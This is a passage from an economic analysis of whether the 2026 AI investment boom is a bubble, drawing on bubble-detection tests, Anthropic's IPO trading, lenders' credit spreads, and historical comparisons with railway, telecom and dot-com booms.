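The 2011 test was positive for almost every company even before the AI boom, which Sarkar and Wells consider implausible. Their version dates Nvidia's explosive period from January to late summer 2024. TSMC's began in September 2025 and Micron's in October, and both were still under way when the data ended in 2026. For the Nasdaq index, their test found no explosive period between 2020 and 2026, though it did find one from April 1995 to September 2000.

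Six positives out of twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. The threshold flags about one random walk in ten, so one false alarm among twelve companies would be normal. On a stricter check, only Micron's growth was clearly faster than a random walk. In simulations, the test also missed more than a third of short bubbles that began halfway through the data. None of the twelve companies is an independent model developer, so these results concern the developers' suppliers and largest competitors.

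### Why rising earnings can look like a bubble

The more serious weakness, which Wang and Chen also point out, is that explosive earnings produce explosive prices. Sarkar and Wells note that Nvidia's episode began after unexpectedly strong results and ended when analysts stopped raising their forecasts so sharply. They take this match as support for their method, but a fairly priced share would also follow earnings news. Nvidia's shares did not crash when the episode ended. Two months later they reached $147, about eight times their price in January 2023.

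*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the Phillips, Shi and Yu test detects a bubble where none exists. The paper simulated share prices in an economy where a new technology raises dividend growth for some years and then fades. Investors in the simulation foresee this and pay exactly what the dividends are worth, so there is no bubble. The test was set to give false alarms 5% of the time, but it detected a bubble in 93% of simulations when applied to share prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends. Central banks use the test to monitor markets, so a regulator who trusted it could restrain a justified boom.

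The five economists propose using productivity, investment in information technology and patents to estimate the part of the price that technology explains, then testing only the rest for a bubble. The unadjusted test had found two episodes in the dot-com years, a brief one in May 1996 and another from November 1999 to March 2000. After the adjustment, only December 1999 to March 2000 remained. The adjusted test found no explosive behaviour in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025, although there were signals for Apple and Tesla individually.

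A boom itself raises technology investment, so the adjustment may subtract part of the bubble along with the fundamentals. Chen and colleagues accept that a negative result only puts an upper limit on the size of any bubble. In the AI boom, data-centre spending counts as technology investment, so the method treats the disputed spending as a reason for high prices. The positive result for early 2000 is more convincing because the test found a bubble even though the adjustment makes one harder to find.

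### Combining several kinds of evidence

Because each method can fail in its own way, Wang and Chen propose five steps that check one another. The analyst first establishes how much of a company's business really depends on AI, because marketing overstates it. The second step estimates fundamental value under several scenarios and measures the excess of the price over it:

$$RE=\log P-\log \hat F$$

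A share that costs $150 against an estimate of $100 has an excess of 0.41. The third step is to apply the explosive-growth test, preferably to this excess or to a valuation ratio, because raw prices are misleading in a fast-growing industry. This step also includes fitting a second model, the log-periodic power law, which describes a price that accelerates towards a critical date while swinging more and more quickly. That model has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price histories that are not bubbles.

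The fourth step is to track hype, through news coverage, share sales and money flowing into AI funds, and check whether it is growing faster than earnings. The fifth is to check whether the spending on equipment can pay for itself. A segment in which prices and fundamentals rise together is a "boom". If prices rise faster than fundamentals and the spending looks unlikely to pay off, the segment is a "bubble risk". If it also depends on outside financing, it is a "fragile bubble".

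Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", though they ran none of the tests themselves. The framework explains how Nvidia can test positive for a bubble without being badly overpriced, since its profits rose with its share price. An independent developer could be priced far above any reasonable estimate of its value but lack a price history long enough to test.

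### What happened to industries that doubled

Regulators and investors mostly want to know whether a fast rise in prices is likely to end in a crash. Eugene Fama has argued that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles, because identifying one would mean being able to predict its end. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested his claim in *Bubbles for Fama*, using US industries from 1926 to 2014 and other countries from 1985.

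Greenwood (2018) describes how they chose the cases. They took every US industry since 1928 whose shares had more than doubled in two years and had also beaten the market by more than 100 percentage points. There were 40. They counted a crash if the industry then fell by 40% within two years, as LeCompte, in *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns*, explains. Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed, and 17 of those lost at least 20% in a single month, according to the finance blog The Irrelevant Investor. The risk grew with the size of the rise:

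| Rise over two years | Chance of a crash within the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Fama was still partly right, because average returns after these rises were not unusually low. Prices often kept climbing before they fell. If an industry's share prices stand at 100 after doubling, climb to 160 and then drop 40%, they end at 96, so an investor who bought at 100 loses only 4%. US share prices doubled after Robert Shiller warned of a bubble in December 1996, and even their 2003 low was above the level at the time of his warning. A crash is therefore likely after a doubling, but the doubling is a poor guide to when to sell.

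Greenwood and colleagues also found that volatility, trading volume, sales of new shares and the path of the price during the rise helped to separate the industries that crashed from those that did not. The first three were conspicuous in AI in late 2026. Nvidia had its worst week since 2008, then rose nearly 30% on the next trading day. In Anthropic's first ten trading days, investors traded about 2.3 billion of its shares, twice the number it had sold. Three of the four largest listings ever (Anthropic, SpaceX and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix) took place between June and November, according to Associated Press figures.

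Greenwood acknowledges that forty cases is a small sample, and some are not independent because they belong to the same market-wide booms. The study also covers whole industries, and SpaceX is only partly an AI company. Still, the combination of a large rise, heavy issuance and large price swings has preceded crashes more often than not. It is more useful to investors than the explosive-growth test because it forecasts an outcome.

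### AI suppliers' earnings multiples compared with 2000

The price-to-earnings ratio divides a company's value by its yearly profit. If a mature company is worth 20 times its profit, a company valued at 60 times must triple its profit to be fairly priced, even if its share price stays the same. In October 2025, UBS put the leading AI shares at about 35 times expected profit, compared with about 60 times for the internet leaders of the late 1990s. Cisco, which Michael Burry compares with Nvidia, traded at well over 100 times its profit in March 2000.

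Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio had become much lower by late 2026. The company was worth $3.6 trillion on 19 November, according to the Associated Press. Its accounts for the six months to July imply about $116 billion of pre-tax profit, excluding gains on its shareholdings. At that pace, and assuming a 17% tax rate, it earns about $190 billion a year, which gives a ratio of 19. The ratio was probably about 30 in early October, at its record share price.

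Nvidia's price-earnings ratio is far lower than Cisco's was in 2000, but it could be misleading if Nvidia's current profit doesn't last. Chipmakers' shares look cheapest at the height of a boom, because profits are then unusually large. If Nvidia's customers cut their orders and its profit halved, its ratio would double to 38 at the same share price. Some of those customers also buy with money or guarantees from Nvidia, so part of its profit depends on continued financing.

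Anthropic looks much more like the companies of 2000. Its adjusted operating profit was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or $10 billion annualized, and after one day of trading the company was valued at about 175 times the annualized figure. It made an operating loss under standard accounting, so the ratio can't be calculated on that basis. To justify its price, Anthropic would have to become a much larger company with healthy margins, while Nvidia only has to keep earning what it already earns.

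### Anthropic's flotation as a price signal

Anthropic's last private funding round before its flotation, in May, valued it at $965 billion. Two days before trading began, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Blakeley (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us*. Demand was strong enough for it to sell 980 million at $83, and its banks then used their option to buy more, bringing the total raised to $93.5 billion.

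The table shows how the price moved and compares the company's value with Sacra's estimate of $80 billion in annualized revenue in October. The value is based on about 18 billion shares, the number that the Associated Press's figures imply.

| 2026 | Share price | Company value | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 19 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | 25 |
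| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | 22 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion | 18 |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion | 17 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion | 27 |

The close on 24 November comes from Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, and the last two prices from 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). Other reports give lower company valuations at the same share prices. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put the first day's close at $1.3 trillion, which implies about 13.4 billion shares. The higher valuations probably include shares that Anthropic has yet to issue to employees and holders of its convertible notes. Private rounds usually count such shares, so the higher valuations are the right ones to compare with May's $965 billion. Even at the lowest share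 price, Anthropic's valuation was well above that.

#### What moved the price

Anthropic listed in a bad week for US stocks. On its first day of trading, the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on that exchange, fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026), and US indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By the end of that week, the S&P 500 and the Dow had both fallen into a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a recent high.

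On the following Monday, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and its shares jumped nearly 30%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). That added about $1 trillion to its value in a day. A large part of Nvidia's autumn fall was therefore due to the scandal around Huang, so the fall is weak evidence that investors had lost faith in AI.

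Other AI shares rose with Nvidia that day, but Anthropic's did not. An analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called the drop below the offer price "the real price discovery". Nine days later the shares were at a record high. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, thinks the listing should not be judged on two such weeks.

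The size of the swings shows that the share price is only loosely tied to fundamental value. Between 25 November and 3 December the shares rose 64%, adding about $850 billion to the implied value of the whole company. Suppose an investor values a developer as a 10% chance of a huge payoff in ten years, discounted at 12% a year. To justify a 64% rise, the chance would have to grow to over 16%, or the discount rate would have to fall to about 6.6%. Little that Anthropic or its customers did in those six trading days could have changed a sensible estimate by that much. At least one of the two prices was therefore far from fundamental value, but the trading doesn't show which.

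#### What a public price adds

A private funding round sets a price only once every few months, and that price is partly set by suppliers who have other reasons to pay it. Anyone can influence the daily price of a listed share by buying it or betting against it. These investors all use the same accounts and don't get the special terms that private investors negotiate.

However, few of the shares trade for now, since Anthropic sold only about 1.13 billion, or 6% of the total. 快科技 attributes part of the price swings to this scarcity. Index funds add to the scarcity because they must buy at any price. Reuters reported an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that these funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, or about $34 billion worth at $100 a share. The index company MSCI planned to add Anthropic at the close on 30 November, in the middle of the recovery,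 and the German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) expected Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 to push the price higher still.

The recovery is therefore weaker evidence about Anthropic's prospects than its size suggests. The price will become more informative once the lock-ups end.

### Lenders' prices

Lenders have less reason than shareholders to care how big AI gets. A bondholder receives at most the agreed interest and repayment, so a bond's price depends mainly on the chance of default. Suppose a company owes $10 billion and is equally likely to end up worth $300 billion or $20 billion. It can repay its lenders in either case, but its shares would be worth $290 billion in the first and $10 billion in the second, an average of $150 billion, ignoring interest.

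| Change in outlook | Shares | Lenders |
|---|---|---|
| The good outcome improves to $600 billion | Double to $300 billion | Repaid in full, as before |
| The bad outcome worsens to $5 billion | Fall 3% to $145 billion | Lose half their money in one case out of two |

Share prices are thus better evidence of what investors hope for, and bond prices are better evidence of whether a company might fail. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues observed that share prices had "run far ahead of debt market pricing". As the example shows, neither market need be wrong, because better prospects for the winners would raise share prices without changing bond prices. But the two markets would contradict each other if a company's shares were valuable only because of a small chance of enormous success. Its lenders would then lose money in most outcomes, and should charge it far more than an ordinary borrower.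 Private credit funds were charging AI companies almost the same as other borrowers.

By the autumn, lenders were charging at least one company much more. The usual measure is the credit spread, the extra yield on a company's bond over a government bond of the same length. Roughly, it equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the money that lenders would lose:

$$\text{spread}\approx h\times(1-R)$$

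A bond's yearly chance of default can be estimated by dividing its spread, the extra yield over government bonds, by the fraction lenders would lose in a default. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded more than 16% in October 2026, a spread of about 11 percentage points if government bonds yielded about 5%. If lenders expected to recover 40%, the yearly chance of default was about 18%, or roughly 63% over five years, in line with the probability Reuters reported. This probably overstates the danger, since lenders also want to be paid for bearing risk. If a quarter of the spread were such a payment, the five-year chance would be about 52%.

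A neocloud that borrows at 16% can hardly make money by renting out chips, however strong demand is. On $10 billion of new debt, it would pay $1.6 billion a year in interest, compared with $700 million at 7%. High yields can therefore help cause the default that lenders fear, because a company that has to refinance at such rates may run out of cash.

CoreWeave's yield is a poor guide to borrowing costs for the hyperscalers, which have large profits from other businesses. Investors had bought about $450 billion of AI-related bonds by early September, so strong borrowers could still raise money. Rising interest rates affect the hyperscalers too, though, and Reuters named higher infrastructure costs as a concern for investors in November. Rising rates also lower the value of distant profits. An increase in the discount rate from 12% to 13% cuts the present value of a payoff ten years away by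 about 8.5%, even if investors' expectations for AI don't change.

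## Comparisons with railways, telecoms and dot-com companies

Share and bond prices reflect what investors expect, whereas the outcomes of past booms are known. People who debate AI investment mostly compare it with British railways in the 1840s, American telecoms around 2000 and the dot-com companies of the same period.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway when the boom known as the Railway Mania began in 1844. Share prices more than doubled between 1843 and autumn 1845, by which time promoters had put 562 new schemes before Parliament, according to Quinn and Turner (2020), in *Democratising Speculation*. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of line during the boom, and companies had built about 4,000 of them by the early 1850s. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, gives the mileages and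 estimates total investment at about £180 million over ten years, when the country's yearly output was £460–600 million. At the peak, railway investment was about 7% of GDP and half of all investment, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*.

Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. They bought part-paid shares, for which a buyer might pay £1 of a £20 price at first and owe the other £19, which the company would call for as it built the line. Someone with £50 could therefore buy 50 shares. If the price of each share rose by £1, he could sell them and double his money, but if he kept them he had to pay another £950.

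Railway companies' calls on shareholders for further payments kept construction going long after share prices began to fall. Prices peaked in 1845 and fell for about four years, while railway spending rose until 1847 and was still far above its 1845 level when prices reached their lowest point. Compute commitments could have a similar effect. Anthropic's computing bill, for example, will rise steeply from late 2027 whatever happens to its share price, unless it cancels some contracts. A fall in AI share prices might therefore take years to slow the building of data centres.

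The railways cost more to build and run, and attracted fewer passengers, than promoters had forecast. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10% a year, but dividends on ordinary railway shares averaged about 2.8% between 1849 and 1858. Government bonds paid about 3% without the risk. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that reliable figures available at the time already pointed to too little demand.

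Experience did little to protect investors. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner examined investor records and found very few naive investors. Railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. Chipmakers and cloud companies may therefore not make good investors in AI developers just because they know their customers' business.

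Historians disagree about how well the money was spent. Quinn and Turner call the bubble a deeply inefficient way to create a national network. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that it was wasteful but argues that central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced something worse, because hardly anyone then understood what the demand for railways would be. Quinn and Turner seem to be comparing the bubble with what a well-informed planner would have done, while Odlyzko compares it with what the planners of the time could have done.

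They also disagree about the damage to everyone else. Quinn told the economist Tim Harford that a burst bubble has limited effects when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s (*Are bubbles good, actually?*, 2025). The economist Paul Krugman describes a nasty recession brought on by plunging capital spending. Both may be right, since an industry that makes up half of a country's investment can cause a recession by cutting back, even if no bank fails.

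### American telecoms, 1996 to 2002

A 1996 law opened America's local telephone markets to new companies. Old and new carriers then built networks for an expected surge in internet traffic. Executives at the carrier WorldCom said publicly for years that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. In the late 1990s it was actually doubling about once a year.

The carriers bought equipment from firms such as Lucent and Nortel. In October 2000 Lucent's chief executive, Rich McGinn, told analysts that large customers had been slow to buy its optical equipment and that smaller companies with doubtful credit had bought much of it, according to CNN Money's *Lucent warns on 4Q* (2000). Many of those companies could buy only because Lucent lent them the money. Treasury & Risk (2002) describes a sales team that ignored warnings about customers' credit and used Lucent-backed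 loans to keep revenue growing at the double-digit rates investors liked.

Lucent normally recorded a sale when it delivered the equipment, provided it expected to be paid. If the customer later failed, Lucent charged the lost loan as an operating expense in that year and left the original sale in its revenue. The figures below come from Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002), except the figure for loans in use in 2000, which Redfield's *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (2001) quotes from an earlier filing.

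| Lucent, year to 30 September | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28.9 billion | $21.3 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Result from continuing operations | +$1.4 billion | –$14.2 billion | –$11.8 billion |
| Loans and guarantees promised to customers | $8.1 billion | $5.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Of which in use | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Set aside for expected losses | Not given | $2.1 billion | $1.0 billion |

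By September 2001 Lucent expected to lose 70% of what its customers had drawn on its loans. At its gross margin of about 40%, Lucent earned $40 million on equipment sold for $100 million, so losing 70% of a loan for the full price turned that profit into a $30 million loss. Lucent had also sold some customer loans to a separate trust, much as technology companies now keep data-centre debt in separate vehicles. In September 2002 the trust held about $350 million of loans to five customers, all in default. Lucent's insurance subsidiary had taken on the credit risk but reinsured most of it.

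Bad loans caused only a small part of the losses. Lucent's charges for customer financing were about $2.6 billion over the two years, a tenth of its $26 billion of losses. Far more of the damage came from solvent customers that cut their purchases. The five largest customers of Lucent's main division accounted for 40–45% of the fall in that division's revenue each year, and Lucent attributed a smaller part to customers in financial trouble. The Register's *Nortel in black pit of despair* (2002) reports that Nortel's revenue fell from $27.95 billion to $17.5 billion in 2001, that it had a net loss of $27.3 billion, and that it was cutting its workforce from 95,000 to 45,000. Nortel's *Form 10-K* lists $1.12 billion of customer loans in use at the end of 2002, of which Nortel expected to lose $824 million.

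The SEC (2004) charged Lucent with fraud for wrongly recording about $1.15 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, about 4% of the total. According to the complaint, staff gave customers side agreements and credits to get them to buy, and hid these from Lucent's accountants. One disputed sale was $125 million of software to Winstar, a new carrier that Lucent was also financing. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate.

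#### Swapping fibre for revenue

Carriers also sold network capacity to each other. Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of fibre capacity. Each records $100 million of revenue at once, but treats its purchase as an investment and spreads the cost over, say, 20 years, at $5 million a year. Both report a first-year profit of $95 million on the swap, although neither has gained any cash.

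Investigators said Qwest had used this method, according to CRN's *Qwest Communications Restates Nearly $1B in Revenue*. Qwest removed $950 million of swap revenue from its accounts and said its former auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the original accounting. Global Crossing, which filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, told Congress that its swaps were lawful and fully disclosed, according to Channel Futures' *Tricks of the Trade*. Billy Tauzin, chair of the House committee that held hearings that autumn, called both companies' deals "sham transactions", according to Light Reading's *A Congressional hearing on Qwest and GlobalX's capacity swaps*.

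When telecom companies swapped network capacity, the sales were a poor measure of demand because neither side had to want what it bought. AI developers do use the computing power they buy with their suppliers' money, but the accounting is similar in one way, because Nvidia records the sale at once and any loss on its stake in the buyer later.

When the telecoms boom ended, carriers had far more long-distance fibre than they could use. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts the waste at about $100 billion. Shareholders and lenders bore the losses, and later owners bought the networks cheaply and gradually filled them with traffic.

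### Dot-com companies

Internet start-ups built fewer assets that could outlast them. They spent investors' money on websites, warehouses, staff and, above all, winning customers before rivals did. Much of the money for winning customers went on advertising on other internet companies' sites. If a start-up raises $10 million and spends $6 million of it advertising on a second start-up's site, the second has $6 million of revenue. Investors who value the second start-up at 20 times revenue will pay $12 million for a tenth of it, and it can spend part of that on advertising with a third.

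Sometimes two dot-com sites exchanged advertising space without any money changing hands, and both recorded revenue. From January 2000, US accounting rules allowed this only if a company could point to similar space it had sold for cash. Larger companies used other methods. In 2005 the SEC charged Time Warner over its internet business AOL, alleging that AOL had given customers the money to buy advertising they would not otherwise have bought. Time Warner paid a $300 million penalty without admitting or denying the charge.

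When investors stopped funding dot-com start-ups, the start-ups stopped advertising. Yahoo was profitable and had a popular site, but its revenue fell from $1.1 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001. Model developers are exposed in the same way because they sell access to their models to start-ups that pay with venture money.

The Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Ordinary shareholders took most of the loss. Banks had lent little to the start-ups, and the recession of 2001 was mild. Webvan and Pets.com closed, while Amazon lost more than 90% of its market value and later became one of the largest companies in the world.

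### AI beside the three booms

The table compares AI with these earlier booms. The telecoms figure covers the 1990s rise in all American investment in information technology, which the BIS compared with AI spending. The AI figure divides Goldman Sachs's $765 billion for 2026 by American GDP of about $32 trillion, so it is too high by whatever amount companies spend abroad.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, 1996–2002 | Dot-com companies | AI, late 2026 |
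|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of GDP | About 7% at the peak | About 2%, with other IT | About 1% in 2000, all venture funding | Up to 2.4% |
| Profits of the main funders | None; households' savings | Old carriers profitable, new ones not | None; venture funds and shareholders | Hyperscalers and Nvidia very profitable |
| Debt | Little from banks; shareholders owed calls | Heavy at new carriers | Little | Over $680 billion borrowed in 2026 by October |
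| Use of capacity when built | Trains ran, below forecast | Much fibre idle | Many sites with few paying customers | Nearly full |
| Life of the assets | Many decades | Decades | Short, apart from brands and software | Chips three to six years, buildings about 20 |
| Suppliers funding customers | Little | $8.1 billion promised by Lucent alone | Advertising deals | About a quarter of investment in AI firms, 2021–2025 |
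| Users' willingness to pay | Real, but too little for the cost | Real, but prices fell | Weak; many services free | About $118 billion a year to OpenAI and Anthropic, though most ChatGPT users pay nothing |

The quarter in the last column is the circular part of the investment that Zhang counted, and it includes money from some investors that are the recipient's customers rather than its suppliers.

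As a share of GDP, annual AI spending is still well below railway investment, but the gap is narrower over several years. Railway investment totalled 30–39% of one year's GDP. If AI spending rises steadily to Goldman's $1.6 trillion in 2031, the six-year total will be about $7 trillion, or 22% of one year's American GDP.

### Profitable funders and busy chips

The most important difference from all three booms is that AI's largest funders earn enormous profits. In autumn 2025 this was the standard answer to comparisons of Nvidia with Lucent. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025), a venture investor's comparison of the two companies, listed Nvidia's cash flow, its good credit rating, its rich customers and their full data centres as reasons history would not repeat itself. Nvidia's support for its customers has grown a great deal since.

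| | Lucent, September 2000 | Nvidia, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $28.9 billion | About $350 billion |
| Yearly pre-tax profit | $2.4 billion | About $232 billion |
| Loans, guarantees and promises to rent capacity | $8.1 billion | About $145 billion |
| The same, as a share of revenue | 28% | 41% |
| The same, in years of profit | 3.4 | 0.6 |

The revenue and profit given for Nvidia are its figures for the six months to July, multiplied by two. The $145 billion consists of the Ohio guarantee for OpenAI, the promises to rent unsold capacity and the older guarantees for neoclouds. All three are maximum amounts, and the Ohio guarantee starts only in 2028.

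Relative to sales, Nvidia has promised more than Lucent had, but it could pay the whole sum from about seven months of profit, while Lucent would have needed more than three years. Lucent's operations were also using up cash in 2000, when it still reported a profit. Including the $99 billion of shares that Nvidia owns, some of them in companies that are not customers, raises Nvidia's total to about a year's profit. Just before the telecom crash, financing by the five largest equipment makers exceeded 123% of their combined earnings, according to *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025).

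Boom-time profits also disappear quickly. Lucent's revenue fell by 57% in two years, and its gross margin fell by about 30 percentage points. If the same happened to Nvidia, its revenue would fall to about $150 billion and its gross margin to 45%. After roughly $30 billion of other costs, it would still earn about $37 billion a year before write-offs. Nvidia would therefore survive a decline that nearly destroyed Lucent, but its profit would be 84% lower, and its shareholders would probably lose a similar proportion of their investment.

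Suppliers can lose orders even when their customers are profitable. The large phone companies that bought from Lucent were sound businesses, but they cut their orders because they had enough equipment. A strong funder is also not necessarily a good investment. According to *Why the bursting of the AI bubble*, an opinion article in The Globe and Mail, seven of the ten most valuable companies of 1999, including Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, together lost 60% over the next ten years.

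The second large difference is that customers use AI chips as soon as the chips are running. New fibre could go unused for years because few homes had connections fast enough to fill it. In 2026 AI companies were short of computing, which makes an immediate glut like the one in 2001 unlikely.

Equipment can be in heavy use and still lose money. The railways of the 1840s carried passengers from the day they opened, but their shareholders earned a return of only 2.8%. Some of today's computing capacity is used to answer questions from people who pay nothing, and some is used to train models with investors' money. If that money ran short, chips that are now scarce could be idle within months.

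### Weak customers and borrowed money

The AI boom most closely resembles the telecom boom in that a supplier is using its financial strength to help customers buy more than they otherwise could. Nvidia's neocloud customers are in roughly the same position as Lucent's small carriers. Lenders already doubt one of them, CoreWeave, despite Nvidia's support.

Lucent's large customers were already holding back when its weak ones were buying, whereas in 2026 the hyperscalers were still spending heavily. Nvidia's bad debts would matter much more if the hyperscalers slowed down and neoclouds and developers made up for the lost sales. This shift would not be clear from Nvidia's accounts, but the growth of its guarantees in 2026 suggests that weaker customers are becoming more important to its plans.

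Nvidia's higher margin also helps when a customer doesn't fully repay a loan. Lucent lost $30 million on $100 million of equipment when it recovered only 30% of the loan. With a 75% margin and the same recovery, Nvidia would make $5 million, assuming it could not have sold the chips to another customer.

The AI boom also resembles the earlier ones in its shift from cash to debt, the part of the comparison that has changed most since 2025. The Globe and Mail puts the hyperscalers' debt financing at about $570 billion in 2026. Quinn's reassuring comparison with the 1840s is also weaker now, because the largest American banks are no longer outside the boom. However, much of the nearly $1 trillion of exposure that the Fed counted is ordinary lending to technology firms and utilities that could survive an AI bust.

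### How much three booms can prove

Railways, telecoms and dot-coms are a very small sample of investment booms. If only 37% of booms ended in a crash, three picked at random would still all crash about one time in twenty. The telecom and dot-com booms were also largely one event, with the same investors and the same fall in the stock market. Counting them as one leaves two cases, and two booms picked at random would both crash about one time in twenty even if the true rate were only 22%. People also chose these examples because they ended badly, which makes the evidence weaker still.

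Writers on bubbles often leave out booms that did not end in a financial crisis. Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, a standard history, did so explicitly. Odlyzko's *This time is different* uses this example to explain why a large and successful boom is almost missing from the literature.

That boom was Britain's first great railway mania, in the 1830s. Investors put about £70 million into railways, equivalent to about $2 trillion in the United States in 2010. Share prices soared in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed, but shareholders kept paying calls, the further instalments due on their shares, through depressions and financial panics. In January 1840, excluding the three best lines, railways on which investors had spent £18.0 million were worth £14.9 million. Some owners paid others to take their shares, to escape future calls.

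In June 1835 an investor who had paid £10 on a London and South Western Railway share could sell it for only £5.50. By the end of 1843 that investor, after paying every call and taking up every offer of new shares, had spent £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. The dividend for the second half of 1844 came to 9.7% a year on the money invested. This company did better than most, but average dividends on 52 established railways rose from 4.3% in early 1843 to 7.3% in 1847. The company's share price had been too low for years, the opposite of a bubble. A steep fall in AI shares would therefore not prove that the investment had failed.

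Prices do not always fall back after a boom. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) reports that the asset manager GMO examined more than 300 cases in which a price rose far above its long-term trend. It found a few in which the world had really changed, including oil after 1970 and the stock markets of some developing countries, such as India. This wider sample suggests that such cases are rare, but GMO defines a bubble by price alone, and its sample includes commodities and whole stock markets as well as new technologies. Of the 40 fast-rising American industries that Greenwood and colleagues studied, 19 did not crash within the next two years.

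A crash is also weak evidence of whether the technology worked. London's Thames Tunnel, finished in the 1840s, cost about £600,000, more than three times the first estimate, and its investors lost everything. Engineers based later underwater tunnels on the method first used there. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, as Harford recounts, and most of the rest went to consumers.

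If an AI developer grew to be worth $31 trillion, as investors hope, it would earn about $1.2 trillion a year. If it kept 3.7% of the value it created, Nordhaus's average for the whole economy, that value would have to exceed $30 trillion a year, more than a quarter of the world's present output. A dominant company can keep much more than the average. Still, AI could be extremely useful and leave most of its investors with a loss.

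Comparisons with the past also depend on which features people pick. The investment firm Payden quotes the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's warning that historical analogies often mislead more than they clarify. Odlyzko himself told Harford that he is not impressed by comparisons between railways and AI, because people in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. In his view, this makes AI the riskier bet. The same uncertainty could also mean that people are underestimating AI's uses, as most people underestimated the internet's in 1995.

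Investors in 1845 had a better precedent than anyone has for AI. Ten years earlier, in the same country, people who ignored the sceptics and kept paying into railways had done well. Odlyzko argues that this success was a large part of why so many people put their savings into the Railway Mania.

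## How many model developers can survive

American car output grew for decades while most carmakers disappeared. AI use could likewise grow while a few companies get rich and dozens fail, so share prices and bond yields are a poor guide to how many developers will survive. Earlier industries and the fates of AI developers since 2023 are better guides.

### Shakeouts in cars, tyres and televisions

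The counts below come from *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, for which the economist Steven Klepper dated the entry and exit of every producer he could identify in several new American industries.

| Industry | Producers at the peak | Producers decades later | Leaders' share in 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | 9 | Over 80% for three firms |
| Tyres | 278 | 43 | Over 70% for four firms |
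| Televisions | 105 | 21 | Industry not yet started |

Weak demand did not cause these falls. Buenstorf and Klepper report in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* that the number of tyre producers dropped from 278 in 1922 to 122 in 1929 while output grew strongly. About 7.6% of tyre firms left the industry each year until 1922, and about 19.7% left each year from then until 1930.

Klepper's explanation is that research pays better for a bigger firm. In his model, a firm that spends r on research lowers the cost of each unit by a·g(r), where a measures how good the firm is at research. A firm that makes q units therefore gains

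$$q\,a\,g(r)-r$$

Research that makes a model cheaper to run costs the same however much the developer sells, but the savings grow with sales. Suppose a $1 billion project makes each answer from a model a tenth of a cent cheaper. A developer that serves 2 trillion answers a year saves $2 billion, while one that serves 500 billion saves $500 million and loses money on it. The bigger developer does more research, improves faster and takes more customers, and prices fall until the smallest firms have to leave.

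Firms that enter an industry early have more time to grow. Of the 105 firms that started making tyres between 1901 and 1911, 11 became leaders, compared with 5 of the 406 that started between 1912 and 1925. Among television makers, about 10% of early entrants and 1% of later ones became leaders. Most of today's best-known AI developers are early entrants by this standard. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and 01.AI to 2021–2023. New developers are still appearing, including AMI Labs in Paris, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun launched in 2026 with €890 million. In the industries Klepper studied, the number of firms began to fall steeply around the time new ones stopped arriving, so AI has probably not reached that stage.

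Starting early did not guarantee success. Olds and Locomobile led the early car industry, and General Electric and RCA led early semiconductors, but firms founded by former employees of the leaders later overtook many of them. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were likewise founded by people who left OpenAI.

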